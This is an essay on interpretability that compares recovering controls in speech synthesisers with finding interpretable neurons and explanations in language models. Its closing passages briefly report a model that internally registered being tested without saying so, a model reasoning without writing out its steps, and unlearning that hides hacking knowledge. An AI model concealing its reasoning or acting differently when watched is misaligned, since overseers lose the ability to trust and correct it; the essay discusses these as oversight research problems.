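Sadok and colleagues needed only a few seconds of synthetic sound to find the F2 directions in their autoencoder, but this worked only because phoneticians already knew what F2 was and how to vary it independently. Locatello and colleagues' theorem explains why some outside help of this kind is necessary. If recovering controls always depends on a theory of what the controls should be, it will be harder in language models, because nobody has a theory of thought comparable to the source-filter model of speech.

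One substitute is an existing list of topics, like the Stack Exchange tags, and another is ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, just as a speech autoencoder isn't explicitly trained to represent pitch. The descriptions still became more informative during training, probably because the copies had already learned what words mean. Language supplies far more concepts than acoustics does, but no formula connects them to a network's internal values.

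The network's own neurons might also be enough. In the theorem's simplest case, a researcher can rotate the axes of a code without affecting the data. Rotating the axes of the neurons, however, would change what the network calculates, because it applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. This is a reason to treat individual neurons as the right units, and it doesn't apply to the individual numbers in the residual stream.

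In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this claim is largely correct. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of that early evidence, now thinks they misread it. In preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, and another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

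Many neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things had acquired those responses in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If most neurons are like this, researchers could discover the factors in a language model by studying it, without starting from a theory. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

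The number of neurons is a problem even if each has a clear job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. In one model, switching off about 92 per cent of the neurons tested increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models, though in one by a factor of only 1.4.

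DECtalk's engineers had a much smaller version of this problem, with rules that were easy to read one at a time but hard to follow together. Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people couldn't manage. That might make the numbers workable, but people would then have to trust the agents' explanations.

The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether an explanation can predict what a model will do with unfamiliar input, such as gibberish or an attempt to get round its safety training. The source-filter model passes a test of this kind, because Klatt could calculate how moving F1 would change the strength of the higher formants, even for a vowel no one had ever spoken. We can't yet make predictions like that from a list of what neurons usually respond to.

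Two of the largest research groups now give complete explanations of networks lower priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It is having more success turning internal activity into text than fully explaining a network's mechanisms, but doesn't consider the text reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Speech researchers who steer CosyVoice3 without explaining it have made much the same choice.

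### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can hear when a synthesiser skips a word, and software can check whether a request for 200 Hz produced 200 Hz. Explanations of language models are rarely checked so directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once. Probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An untrained synthesiser produces only noise, so anyone who listened to its output would know that none of its features controlled laughter.

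The difference is smaller for qualities of speech that have no units. Researchers who test "sad" or "formal" voices also depend on judges, and those judges make mistakes. For anger, Du and colleagues' automatic measure barely distinguished carefully chosen features from random ones. In text, Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the requested topic but got no points for it from the *AxBench* judge. Experience with emotion in speech is therefore probably a better guide to language models than experience with pitch.

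The quantities that phoneticians wanted back were also few and already had names, so they could list the settings that Klatt's synthesiser had and neural systems lacked. No such list exists for a language model, which may represent anything that people write about. Sutton goes further and argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that nobody should look for simple ways to describe them. If he is right, researchers may recover many useful controls from a language model without ever reaching a complete set.

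People also want different things from speech synthesizers and language models. A phonetician who asks for a higher F2 knows what should change and can check whether it did. Someone overseeing a language model may be looking for a fault that nobody has described yet, in a system whose written reasoning is incomplete. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text is a less complete record of how it reached an answer.

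The four tests of control don't help with this kind of search, because each starts from a named quantity. Written descriptions of internal activity suit it better, since nobody has to choose the quantity in advance. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to find cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, then checked those cases with other methods.

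Leakage in speech codes is a closer parallel to the overseer's problem, because a converted voice can sound right and give no sign of the leakage. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the methods they tested for making a language model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A user who only wants a different voice can ignore whatever is left in the code, but an overseer has to know whether the knowledge is still there, because someone else may be able to recover it.
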